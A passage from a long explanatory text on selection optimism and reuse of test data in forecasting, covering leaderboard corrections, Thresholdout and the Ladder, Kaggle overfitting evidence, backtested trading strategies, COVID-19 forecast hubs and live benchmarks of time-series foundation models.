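They illustrate this with coin flips whose bias depends on the hidden flip of a fair coin. The same numbers can describe an election, with forecasts scored by Brier score. Two candidates, A and B, are equally likely to win. There are 100 questions about the following year, and each event has probability 2/3 if A wins and 1/3 if B wins, independently of the others given the winner. A forecast of q for an event with probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

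| Forecaster | Forecast on every question | Expected score if A wins | Expected score if B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on A | 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| Bets on B | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| Calibrated | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The calibrated forecaster has the best average score but comes second whichever candidate wins, except about 4 percent of the time, when chance variation in the 100 answers lets it finish first. An analyst who keeps the top scorer will therefore nearly always keep a gambler. The gambler's test score is about 0.222, but if it bets the same way on the next period's big event, its expected score is 0.278, which is worse than the calibrated forecaster's. Selection therefore reduces accuracy here, which it did not do in the example of the 20 equal models.

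Paleka and colleagues are not sure that current language models win in this way, since the models' forecasts are not very consistent with one another. But a forecaster can make such a bet without intending to. A model that is overconfident about one central event will make correlated errors on every question that depends on it, and if many such models compete, the ones that happen to be right will rank highest. The same is true of a panel model whose 200 regional forecasts all assume that interest rates will fall.

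Their remedy is to test on several separate periods, moving the forecast date each time so that any one election affects only one period. With five periods, each with its own event and many questions, a gambler has to guess at least four events correctly to beat the calibrated forecaster. The chance of that is 19 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single event. This protection weakens with many candidates. If 20 gamblers guess independently, the chance that at least one gets four or more right is 98 percent.

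### Correcting the leaders of AI benchmarks

Public leaderboards for language models involve the same kind of selection, and many publish enough data to measure how much it inflates the top model's score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *SOTA or Luck?* for the top model on each of 14 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where 173 AI systems had each tried to resolve 500 real software issues.

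Their method, a form of bootstrap resampling, draws a random set of tasks, ranks all the models on them, and records how much higher the winner scores on those tasks than on the full benchmark. The average difference over 5,000 draws estimates how much luck adds to the top score. Each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together, so the method accounts for any similarity between models.

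The standard bootstrap draws as many tasks as the benchmark has. Xu and colleagues draw fewer, 268 for SWE-bench Verified, and scale the result back to the full size. When two models are nearly tied, the gap between their observed scores is mostly noise. The standard bootstrap treats that gap as real, so it underestimates optimism, the amount by which luck inflates the leader's score. Scores from smaller draws vary more, so nearly tied models change places as they would on new tasks. The method overcorrects somewhat when a leader really is far ahead. In one simulation with two models 10 percentage points apart, the true optimism was 0.008 points and the method subtracted 0.18.

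The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded 1 point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The two largest were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders fell from 79.2 to 78.3 percent with the correction. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the correction.

Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other. The leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. They also ran simulations based on SWE-bench Verified in which they knew each model's true score. The winner's uncorrected score was 1.41 points too high. Their method reduced this error to 0.21, the standard bootstrap to 0.46, and a shrinkage estimate to 1.10. Shrinkage probably did so badly because it estimated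 the spread of skill from all 173 systems, including many weak ones, when only a few close rivals were competing for first place. Adding hopeless models to a list of candidates would weaken the shrinkage formula in the same way. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) bases its adjustment on the number of close competitors.

The correction allows for similarity between models but assumes that the test tasks are independent draws from one population. Xu and colleagues tested this assumption by letting tasks from the same source vary together. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks come from 12 software projects, the correction rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points. (The 0.90 above is lower because it averages the corrections for the two tied places.) The correction fell on three of the four other SWE-bench variants and rose on the fourth. On Tau2 Telecom, a customer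 service test with 114 tasks, it rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points when they grouped the tasks into three types of issue.

A panel is much more like the Telecom case. If an analyst applied the method to the 20 equal models by drawing region-quarter rows at random, they would subtract at most about 0.95 points from the winner's lead. The true optimism is 2.8 points with common shocks and 4.3 with serial dependence. Drawing whole quarters, with all 200 regions together, would preserve the common shocks but not the dependence between quarters. Xu and colleagues treat the Telecom result as a sign of sensitivity, not a reliable estimate, because it rests on three groups of tasks. The panel's eight quarters are dependent, so they may hold little more information than three independent ones.

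## Using the same test period again and again

The figures for the best of 20 models apply when the analyst fixed the list before scoring any model. In practice, analysts score a few models, see what worked and design the next ones accordingly. This adaptive reuse of the test period can inflate the final score much more than choosing once from a fixed list of the same length.

Suppose an analyst has one model and 20 ideas for changing it, such as adding a predictor or dropping the oldest data. None of the changes makes a lasting difference, but each shifts the score over the eight test quarters by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the analyst adopts only the best change, the expected gain from luck is 0.93 points. If the analyst adopts every change that improved the score, about ten in all, and their effects add up, the expected gain from luck is 4.0 points. Since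 each change can be adopted or not, this amounts to choosing the best of about a million combinations, even though the analyst scored only 20 changes.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, produced the same effect with a common way of building classifiers. They generated 20,000 rows of random data, each with 10,000 attributes and a label unrelated to any of them, and kept back half of the rows for testing as a holdout set. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and exceeded one standard deviation in each, then had 500 of these vote on the label. The resulting classifier was over 63 percent accurate on the holdout set, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50 percent on new data.

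About 5 percent of the attributes, or 500, pass such a check by luck. Each one shifts the vote by only about 0.015 standard deviations, but together they shift the total by a third of its standard deviation, enough for 63 percent accuracy. Accuracy on the training half was just as high, so comparing the two halves would not have raised suspicion.

### How the test period gets into a model

An analyst working on the 200 regions might find that most of the loss comes from one quarter in which interest rates jumped. Adding an interest-rate predictor lowers the loss, so the analyst keeps it and turns to the next-worst quarter. Each step is sensible, and no test row ever enters the training data, so checking the split would reveal no leakage. But the analyst chose the predictors because they suited what happened in these eight quarters, and the next eight will have different shocks.

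The M5 competition, held on the machine-learning platform Kaggle, shows how reusing a test period can go wrong in a panel. Entrants forecast 28 days of sales for individual Walmart products. During the contest they could see their scores on one 28-day period, but a later period decided the final ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, describes how many leading teams multiplied all their forecasts by between 1.02 and 1.05, which improved their visible scores. They expected sales to keep rising because June sales had been higher than May sales in each of the previous five years, but the pattern broke in June 2016. Some teams from the visible top 100 fell far down the ranking, and some that had avoided multipliers rose by thousands of places.

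A multiplier raises every forecast at once, so whether it helps depends on the period component. The visible score covers only one month of that component, however many products the panel contains. Suppose a model's forecasts are 3 percent too low across the board in the visible month. Multiplying them by 1.03 removes this shared error. If the same model's forecasts are 3 percent too high in the next month, multiplying them by 1.03 makes them about 6 percent too high and quadruples the shared part of the squared error.

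Analysts can also let the test period influence a model without computing any scores on it, because they know what happened in it. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, reports research on the American recession of 2007 to 2009, in which the predictors that would have helped during the crisis were different from those that helped in normal times. An analyst who builds a model today and keeps those years aside for one final test will probably still include credit conditions, which a forecaster in 2006 had much less reason to do. Even if no model is scored on those years before the final test, the analyst's choice of predictors already reflects what happened in them.

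Analysts can also change the evaluation after seeing the scores. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compares methods for forecasting monthly sales on a marketplace for technicians' services. The company's existing method takes the figure for the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent momentum. It ranked second of 19 methods on forecasts of the market total and 23rd of 25 on forecasts for 1,887 individual customers. It still fell from second to 17th when both levels used the same 19 methods and forecast origins. Both rankings are correct, but they measure accuracy at different levels. Analysts who decide which level matters after seeing the scores have another way to make a method come out best.

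### Limiting what the scores reveal

Adaptive reuse does harm because the analyst learns something about the particular rows in the holdout from each score. Theorists have designed procedures that release less of this information, so that analysts can reuse the same holdout many times.

Dwork and colleagues call theirs Thresholdout. The analyst may study the training data freely but can consult the holdout only through the procedure, which works as follows:

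1. The analyst submits a model, and the procedure computes its average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, on both the training set and the holdout.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, plus a little random noise, the procedure returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the procedure returns the holdout average with fresh noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
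4. When the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering.

The noise ensures that no single holdout row can noticeably change the answers, a property called differential privacy. The analyst therefore cannot learn quirks of those rows that the wider population doesn't share. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the model's true average loss until the budget runs out. The number of rows this requires grows with the logarithm of the number of queries. Going from 100 queries to 10,000 takes roughly 60 percent more rows. The requirement grows faster with the budget for failed checks, roughly doubling when that budget quadruples.

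In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When the researchers gave 20 of the attributes a real but weak connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The settings in these experiments were looser than the proof requires, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler rule for competition leaderboards. A new model receives a score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a fixed step. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old best. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, a step of 0.01 allows only about 100 improvements, and the remaining responses contain almost no information. This limits the possible score histories enough that all the models an entrant might submit in response to them can be treated as one long fixed list.

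The table compares how the error grows for a holdout of 10,000 independent rows. It uses the formulas without their constants, so only the comparisons are meaningful. k is the number of models and n is the number of rows.

| Procedure | Order of the error | 100 models | 10,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, all scores released | √(log k / n) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Adaptive design, all scores released, worst case | √(k / n) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
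| Adaptive design with the Ladder | (log k / n)^(1/3) | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The worst case is an attack that requires no skill, in which an entrant submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance and submits their majority vote. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 1.00 makes the score worthless. Blum and Hardt also prove that no procedure can do better than the order in the first row, even for a fixed list.

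These guarantees weaken when several people share a holdout. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of rows the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten analysts in one company, each with a separate record of their best score, would need about ten times as much test data as one analyst would for the same accuracy.

Blum and Hardt give a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best. A model that is no better will beat the previous best by that much about 16 percent of the time. But this standard error is calculated as if rows were independent. In the running example it would be 0.51 points, while the true standard error, with common shocks, is 1.5 points. A model no better than the reference would therefore clear the step about 37 percent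 of the time.

### Evidence from Kaggle that reuse does little harm

Theory describes what could happen with a careless or hostile analyst, but ordinary practice may be much safer. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, using 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle typically splits a competition's test set at random into a public part, which gives entrants a score after each submission, and a private part, which determines the winner. Entrants can adapt to the public part but get no feedback from the private part, so the gap between a model's two scores measures the effect of reuse.

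The gaps were small. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was mostly between −2 and +2 percentage points and roughly symmetric around zero, as chance would produce. In the four largest competitions, one of which had over 35,000 submissions, the two scores differed by about one point at most among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. The researchers found more small differences than chance alone would explain, especially among the best submissions, so some overfitting probably took place, but it was too small to affect the conclusions people drew from the competitions.

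Blum and Hardt had suggested that this might happen because analysts who use the holdout only to check whether a new model is clearly better than their previous best are in effect following the Ladder without knowing it.

Later evidence, including some from forecasting, mostly supports the finding. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) reviewed six contests in which entrants had repeatedly chosen predictors and settings using a validation period as long as the forecast horizon. It found no substantial overfitting to that period. The public leaderboard may have helped, because a drop there would have warned entrants that they were fitting the validation period too closely. *Kaggle Chronicles* puts the average difference between public and private scores across the platform's competitions at 5 to 10 percent of the range of public scores. That average counts differences in both directions,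 so it includes luck as well as overfitting.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied model selection that outsiders cannot see. They cite a case in which Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 language model on one ranking platform and released the best. The number of variants is usually secret, so they calculated how many a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. They applied this to 394 pairs of models from different developers that were ranked next to each other on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Only three of the leads were significant before any correction for selection. When they corrected for 27 hidden variants with a method that is valid however similar the variants are, one remained significant.

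These results are compatible with those from Kaggle. A model's score can change by no more than a point on new test questions and still be useless for ranking two models that differ by less than a point. The calculation assumes that the developer fixed the variants beforehand, so it does not cover variants designed in response to the benchmark's scores.

### Public and private scores from the same quarters

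Roelofs and colleagues compared two random parts of one test set. In a panel, both parts would contain the same periods. Suppose an analyst uses this design for the 20 equal models, with 100 of the 200 regions in a public set, the other 100 in a private set, and all eight quarters in both. The analyst selects the model with the best public score and checks it on the private regions. The table gives the expected leads over the reference model, in points.

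| Assumption | Public lead | Private lead | Gap | Lead in new quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows independent | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Common shocks | 2.95 | 2.36 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Common shocks and serial dependence | 4.38 | 3.98 | 0.40 | 0 |

When the rows are independent, the gap measures all of the selection optimism. With common shocks, the quarters that made the winner look good in the public regions also make it look good in the private ones, so most of the lead it gained by luck remains in the private score. Stronger dependence increases the optimism and shrinks the gap. An analyst who saw a gap of 0.4 points would conclude that selection had done little harm, even though the score overstated the model's lead by 4.4 points.

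The exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found look more like panels than the typical competition does. In one, the public and private parts were not random draws from the same data. In another, the test set of about 4,000 rows came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that changes in the data may be a more pressing problem than reuse of the test set. They also left open whether the result would be the same for contests with numerical outcomes, which most panel forecasts predict.

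Kaggle has also run contests in which the private scores came from a later period. In one sponsored by the trading firm Optiver, entrants predicted the closing prices of hundreds of American shares, and the organisers scored the final models on market data from after the deadline. According to *Kaggle Chronicles*, public scores improved until they were almost perfect, while private scores improved only slightly.

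Thresholdout and the Ladder do not close this gap, because their accuracy guarantees apply to the population from which the holdout rows were independently drawn. If all the rows come from the same eight quarters, that population is the set of regions in those quarters. With a perfectly protected holdout, the analyst would see δ plus the average period component of those quarters, without regional noise. Removing that noise, like adding more regions, barely reduces the selection optimism.

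Thresholdout would also be awkward to run on a panel split by time. Training and test averages differ even for an untuned model, because the two sets contain different shocks. In many checks, the difference would therefore exceed the threshold and use up the budget even without overfitting.

An analyst could instead treat each quarter as one row, which is the right unit if the quarters are independent, but the holdout would then have only eight rows. The standard bound for a fixed list of 20 models, which Blum and Hardt use as their starting point, would guarantee only that all the scores are within 0.65 of their true values on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound allows for the worst possible losses, and actual errors would usually be much smaller. Still, lowering the bound to 0.1 would take 334 independent quarters, or more than 80 years, even without accounting for adaptive reuse.

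Yang and Chen found that the choice of unit matters for language models too. They trained five versions of one model and scored them on a mathematics test and on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects. When they treated every question as a separate draw, the versions' scores had a median correlation of 0.46. When they drew MMLU's subjects as whole blocks, it rose to 0.92. The answers were the same in both calculations. Only the assumption about what a new test would contain changed, and in a panel, a new test contains new quarters.

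One result in Dwork and colleagues does apply to dependent data. If everything the analyst has learned from the holdout fits into k yes-or-no answers, the probability of a misleading final result is at most 2^k times what it would be with an untouched holdout. Suppose a useless model has a 1 percent chance of passing the final test. After three yes-or-no answers about earlier models, that chance is at most 8 percent. After seven, the bound exceeds 100 percent and is useless. An analyst with eight quarters can therefore ask a few yes-or-no questions, provided that the 1 percent allows for common shocks and serial dependence. But the bound applies only to what the analyst learned through those answers, and an economist who remembers 2009 already knows far more about that year than three such answers could provide.

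### When a whole field shares one history

Even an analyst who scores a single model once may be reusing the test period, because other researchers have already studied it. One paper reports that credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, would have helped to forecast the financial crisis. The next researcher adds credit spreads to a model and tests it on years that include the same crisis. The field has then designed, scored and revised a model on one set of events, even though no individual has reused a holdout.

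Inoue and Kilian (2002) made a general version of this argument in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*. They argue that an out-of-sample test, which judges a model on data from after the period used to fit it, gives no protection against data mining, in which researchers try many predictors and report only the best. Once researchers have run the test, they know how every model performed and can try other predictors before they publish. Still, because they worry about data mining, economists often distrust in-sample tests, which use the same data to fit a model and to judge it, unless an out-of-sample test confirms the finding.

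They add that nobody needs to do this deliberately. It also happens when several researchers try different predictors and only the significant results are published. If 20 researchers each use the test period once to test one useless predictor at the 5 percent level, and their results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one finds a significant result.

Their remedy is to use stricter significance thresholds (critical values) that allow for the number of predictors tried. They find that, with suitable thresholds, in-sample and out-of-sample tests are equally reliable when there is nothing to predict. In many practical cases the in-sample test is then better at detecting real predictability because it uses all the data, so they consider its results typically more credible. This conclusion concerns whether a predictor has any relationship with the outcome in the population.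 They treat choosing the better forecasting model as a separate question, since a model that is wrong in some respects can still forecast better. Their warning about out-of-sample tests applies to that choice, but their preference for in-sample tests does not necessarily follow.

Rossi takes a more favourable view of out-of-sample evaluation. She says it helps to reduce overfitting and data mining, though she acknowledges that researchers can mine it too. The two positions are closer than they seem, because an out-of-sample test penalises a model that fits noise in its training data but cannot penalise one that researchers designed around the test data.

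Stricter critical values require a count of the attempts, which researchers in a field don't keep. The approach of Yang and Chen can help because it gives the largest number of attempts for which a result would remain significant. In the simplest version, a finding with a p-value of 0.001 remains significant at the 5 percent level after up to 50 attempts. A reader can then judge whether researchers have tried more than 50 predictors. The p-value must still come from a standard error that allows for dependence.

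Adding countries or products to a panel does not add new time periods. A euro-area panel that begins in 1999 contains the financial crisis and the pandemic once each, whether it follows 5 countries or 19. If several teams test similar models on different countries over those years, their results share the same period components and only weakly confirm one another. Only periods after the model was fixed provide test data that no researcher has used, directly or through the work of others.

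## Whether past winners stayed ahead: finance, epidemics and live benchmarks

In a few fields, researchers have checked how models performed after they were chosen or published. The longest records come from finance, where many winners lost most of their apparent advantage. Epidemic forecasters have kept weekly records since 2020, and in 2026 several groups published continuing tests of general-purpose forecasting models. These records show when performance falls, but selection optimism is only one of four possible causes.

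### Four reasons why a winner falls back

Selection optimism disappears on new data because the luck in a model's test score does not carry over. The inflation from leakage disappears too, but it affects the test score of every model that received the leaked information, including models the analyst rejected. The world can also change, so that a relationship the model learned correctly no longer holds. People may also react to the model. Traders who buy the shares it recommends push up the prices until the profit is gone, and a government that acts on a forecast of rising infections may prevent the rise.

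| Explanation | When the fall appears | Which models fall |
|---|---|---|
| Selection optimism | In the first new period | The winner, by more if the analyst tried many versions |
| Leakage | In the first new period | Every model that had the leaked information |
| Real change in the world | Whenever conditions change | Often many models, including rejected ones |
| Reaction to the model's use | After people start to act on it | Models in use and others like them |

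Reactions to a forecast can also make a model look better. If a retailer orders few units of a product because the forecast was low, it cannot sell more than it ordered, so the forecast will seem accurate.

When a winning model does worse in new periods, the best way to find out why is to compare it with the rejected models. In the example of the 20 equal models, common shocks gave the winner an average lead of 2.8 points in the test period, while the average candidate had no lead. Suppose conditions then change so that every candidate does 2 points worse against the reference model. The average candidate falls from 0 to −2 and the winner from 2.8 to −2. Of the winner's 4.8-point fall, 2 points are real change, which the average candidate also suffered, and 2.8 points are selection optimism. This comparison works only if someone keeps forecasting with the 19 rejected models, and few organisations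 do. The new periods also have common shocks of their own, so a change that looks real may reverse a year later.

### Trading strategies after their launch

A strategy that chooses among many shares is in effect a panel forecast of their returns. Its designers usually judge it by a backtest, a simulation on past prices, and most often quote its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the variability of returns.

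Quantopian was a website where anyone could write and backtest trading programs. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, examined 888 strategies from the site that had at least six months of results on data from after they were developed. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance, so it was almost useless for choosing between strategies.

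A figure that low could arise without overfitting, because six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 1.4 for half a year and 0.7 for a two-year backtest. If the strategies' true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, real differences account for a third of the variance in the backtests (0.25 out of 0.75) and a ninth of the variance in the later results (0.25 out of 2.25). The backtests would then explain only a third of a ninth, or just under 4 percent, of the variation in the later results, even if nobody had tuned anything.

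Wiecki and colleagues provide better evidence of selection optimism. They found that the more a user had backtested a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest results. Repeated tuning would produce this pattern, whereas a change in the market would do so only if it happened to hurt the most heavily backtested strategies more than the others.

Other features of the backtest, including volatility, the largest fall from a peak, and whether the strategy was hedged, were more useful than the Sharpe ratio for predicting later performance. A machine-learning model that combined many such features explained 17 percent of the variation on held-out data, and a portfolio built from its predictions did significantly better than one built from the strategies with the highest backtest Sharpe ratios. That test may have been easier than forecasting a new period, because the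 held-out strategies may have run in the same months as the training strategies. If so, a pattern such as hedged strategies doing better might hold only in markets like the one in those months.

Several of the four explanations apply to the strategy that won Quantopian's first contest. The winner described it in the discussion below the company's post about the paper. The winner had searched the web for lists of shares that did well during the backtest period, such as the best performers of 2013, and bought those. This was leakage, because nobody had such a list at the start of 2013. The winner also adjusted one setting to minimise the worst loss in the backtest, which added selection optimism. The strategy did very well in the contest's month of new data and then collapsed as the market fell. It could profit only from rising prices, so a good month for the whole market had helped it win.

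Investment banks sell products that follow fixed trading rules, such as buying cheap shares or borrowing in low-interest currencies to lend in high-interest ones. These products also tended to do worse after launch than in backtests. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) compared the two for 215 strategies and found a median fall in the Sharpe ratio of 73 percent. *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* (LeCompte) reports from the same study that the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. Only 18 of the strategies did at least as well live as in the backtest, and 65 had a negative live Sharpe ratio.

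Selection alone could produce a fall in the Sharpe ratio from 1.20 to 0.31. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average, which gives a Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 0.31, so the fall is 2.9 standard errors. The best of about 330 independent and equally good versions of a strategy would exceed their true Sharpe ratio by that much on average. If serial dependence made the 10.7 years equivalent to five independent ones, the standard error would be 0.45 and about 27 versions would be enough. Versions of one strategy resemble each other, so a bank would need to try more than this. A bank could easily have done so, but the calculation doesn't show that any did.

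The differences between strategies also suggest selection. According to Suhonen and colleagues, the Sharpe ratios of the most complex strategies fell by over 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest. A strategy with many rules, filters and settings gives its designers more versions to choose from. Copying by other traders is a less natural explanation, since simple rules are easier to copy.

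Markets may also have changed during the live years, which included the financial crisis and a long period of very low interest rates. Comparing only the years closest to the launch limits this effect. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median fall was still 62 percent when Suhonen and his co-authors compared the last three years of each backtest with the first three live years. Slow changes in markets would have less effect over six years than over fifteen, so they are unlikely to be the main cause. However, launches are not randomly timed. If a bank launches a strategy after several years that suited it, those good conditions will often end soon afterwards, and the strategy will do worse than in its backtest even if its designers tried only one version.

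Academic research on share prices allows selection optimism and leakage to be separated from traders' reactions more cleanly. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examines 97 variables that earlier papers had shown to predict differences in returns between shares. It divides each variable's record into three periods: the years in the original study, the years between the end of that study's data and its publication, and the years after publication. Selection optimism and leakage affect only the first period, and most traders can react only once they have read the paper.

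Compared with the original sample period, returns on portfolios built from the predictors were 26 percent lower between the end of that sample and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat 26 percent as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, because some traders may have learned of a predictor before publication. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published research.

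Their other results fit this reading. Returns fell less for predictors that rely on shares that are risky or hard to trade, where exploiting a known pattern is expensive. A general change in markets is a less likely explanation for lower returns after publication, because the papers appeared in different years. A change that hit all the predictors at once would have come before publication for some and after it for others.

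If a similar split applied to the banks' strategies, data mining would account for less than half of the fall in their performance. The comparison is loose because McLean and Pontiff measured returns, while the bank study measured Sharpe ratios. Researchers and banks' product designers also face different pressures, and the banks had more freedom to combine rules than a researcher who tests one variable at a time. The difference between 26 and 73 percent would be surprising if both groups had searched equally hard and nothing else had changed.

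Most panel forecasts have no traders competing against them, so the part of the fall that came from publication should not affect them. A hospital's forecast of admissions does not get worse when other hospitals copy it. Selection optimism, leakage and real change can still make a panel forecast do worse in new periods.

### Epidemic forecasts recorded in advance

In 2020 researchers set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected many teams' weekly forecasts of cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, mainly at the state level. Teams submitted their forecasts before the outcomes occurred, so the outcomes could not leak into them. The hub kept the forecasts of weak teams as well as strong ones.

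The hub had to combine the teams' forecasts into one, and Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023) compared ways to do so in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States*. A trained combination gives more weight to teams that have scored well, which is a milder version of choosing the winner. An untrained one takes the median of all the forecasts and ignores the teams' records.

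Ray and colleagues found that training a combination of forecasts was difficult because the teams' relative performance was unstable over time and individual forecasts were occasionally far out of line with the reported data. They concluded that the equally weighted median was a good choice in these conditions. Giving more weight to past winners could help where some teams had consistently performed well.

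Epidemics come in waves, which can make recent scores misleading. Suppose weekly cases in a state go from 1,000 to 1,500 to 2,250 and then fall to 2,000. One model forecasts 50% growth each week, and another forecasts no change. The growth model forecasts the two rising weeks perfectly, while the no-change model misses by 500 and 750. A combination trained on those weeks would rely heavily on the growth model. In the fourth week, the growth model forecasts 3,375 cases and misses by 1,375, while the no-change model misses by 250. Adding data from other states would not help much if the wave peaked in all of them at about the same time.

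The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub ran a similar exercise for 32 countries. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated its forecasts over 52 weeks from March 2021. The hub's combined forecast scored better than 83 percent of the individual models' forecasts for cases and 91 percent for deaths. To beat it with a single model, an analyst would have had to identify one of the few exceptions in advance. Of the choices about how to combine the forecasts, using the median instead of the mean made the most difference, however the researchers weighted the models.

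Since the teams committed to their forecasts in advance, leakage cannot explain why the leading teams changed in these records. The other three explanations remain. A team may have led by luck. New variants, vaccination and changes in testing altered what the models had to predict. Governments and the public may also have responded to the forecasts, in which case an accurate warning could have received a bad score. Many teams also revised their models during the pandemic, so a change in a team's rank may be due to a change in its method.

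### How often rankings change by chance

The leading model can change from one period to the next by chance, so a new leader is not in itself evidence that the world has changed. In an earlier example, two models had true leads 2 points apart, and the better one won a test 83 percent of the time. In a second, unrelated test period, the winner changes about 29 percent of the time, although neither model has become better or worse. If the true leads are only half a point apart, it changes 48 percent of the time. With 20 equal models, the winner of the first period fails to win the second 95 percent of the time.

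The shrinkage factor from the section on picking the best of many models is also the expected correlation between the candidates' leads in one period and their leads in another, provided that true performance stays the same and the errors in the two periods are independent. With common shocks and serial dependence, the factor in that section's example was 0.16, so even a complete set of scores from the last test period would be a poor guide to the order in the next. Ray and colleagues found that weighting could help when there was a stable record of good performance. Such a record requires a factor much closer to 1.

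An analyst with a long record can look for real change in model rankings by comparing years that are close together with years that are far apart. If the rankings differ only because of independent noise, the 2024 ranking should be as similar to the 2015 ranking as to the 2023 one. If neighbouring years agree more than distant ones, either the conditions that favour particular models last for several years or the models' true accuracy is drifting. In both cases, recent scores deserve more weight than old ones. This comparison needs many periods, and eight quarters are far too few.

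### A live test that seemed to reverse the order

Developers of time-series foundation models face a version of this problem on a larger scale. These are neural networks trained on a huge collection of series so that they can forecast series outside that collection without further fitting. Static benchmarks score them on fixed stretches of history, which may overlap with their training data. *TS-Arena* (2025), a platform for testing the models on new data, gives an example of a less obvious leak. If a model was trained on bus passenger numbers and the benchmark contains metro passenger numbers for the same weeks, the training data already shows which weeks were unusual.

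Live evaluation avoids this by scoring only forecasts that the models made before the outcomes occurred. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LiveHouse-TS*, reported that a live benchmark built from public data streams largely reversed the established order. Three static benchmarks had ranked the models similarly, with Amazon's Chronos-2 first, followed by NXAI's TiRex and Google's TimesFM-2.5. In the live test of eight foundation models, Salesforce's Moirai-2.0 came first and Datadog's Toto-1.0 second, while Chronos-2 fell to seventh and TimesFM-2.5 to eighth.

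The rankings use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which evaluates forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. Lower scores are better, and for a single-number forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error. On squared error, TimesFM-2.5 ranked first in the same live test, Chronos-2 second and TiRex third, so the reversal appears only when the probabilities are scored. Wen and colleagues conclude that Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 make accurate central forecasts but give poor ranges, and that differences in robustness to changing conditions largely explain the reversal.

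The evidence for a reversal is thin, partly because the main results cover only one month, from 1 June to 1 July 2026, and only the ten of the benchmark's 17 datasets that had no gaps. Three of the ten come from Shanghai (air temperature from two providers, and fine-particle pollution), so one spell of unusual weather there could affect three tenths of the score. Another dataset is the number of daily views of Wikipedia's article on time series. Its forecasts run seven days ahead, so only about four non-overlapping forecasts fit in a month.

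The live test also used different series from the static benchmarks, so any real change in ranking could have come from the new period or the new kinds of data. Separating the two would require scoring the models on new periods of the same series.

A more serious problem is that different models' scores do not seem comparable. The table gives figures from the paper for three of the seven methods that scored badly on CRPS and three of the five that scored well. The seasonal naive method repeats the values from the last cycle. The last column shows how much each model's squared error varied between forecasts, which Wen and colleagues use as an indicator of robustness.

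| Model | Bitcoin price, average percentage error | Bitcoin price, CRPS | San Francisco airport temperature, variation in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.0 | 0.112 | 27.0 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.0 | 0.136 | 27.2 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.5 | 0.100 | 25.7 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.7 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.1 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| Sundial | 2.0 | 0.018 | 2.3 |

On Bitcoin prices, Sundial had a larger average percentage error than the seasonal naive method, but its CRPS was less than a fifth as large. Chronos-2 had a slightly smaller percentage error than Chronos-Bolt, an older model from the same family, but its CRPS was 11 times as large. Better forecast ranges could not plausibly explain gaps this large. The CRPS figures for Moirai-2.0, Chronos-Bolt and Sundial are close to their percentage errors written as fractions, as expected if the researchers had divided CRPS by the price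 level. The figures for the other group, which includes Chronos-2 and the seasonal naive method, are about ten times larger, so they are probably on a different scale.

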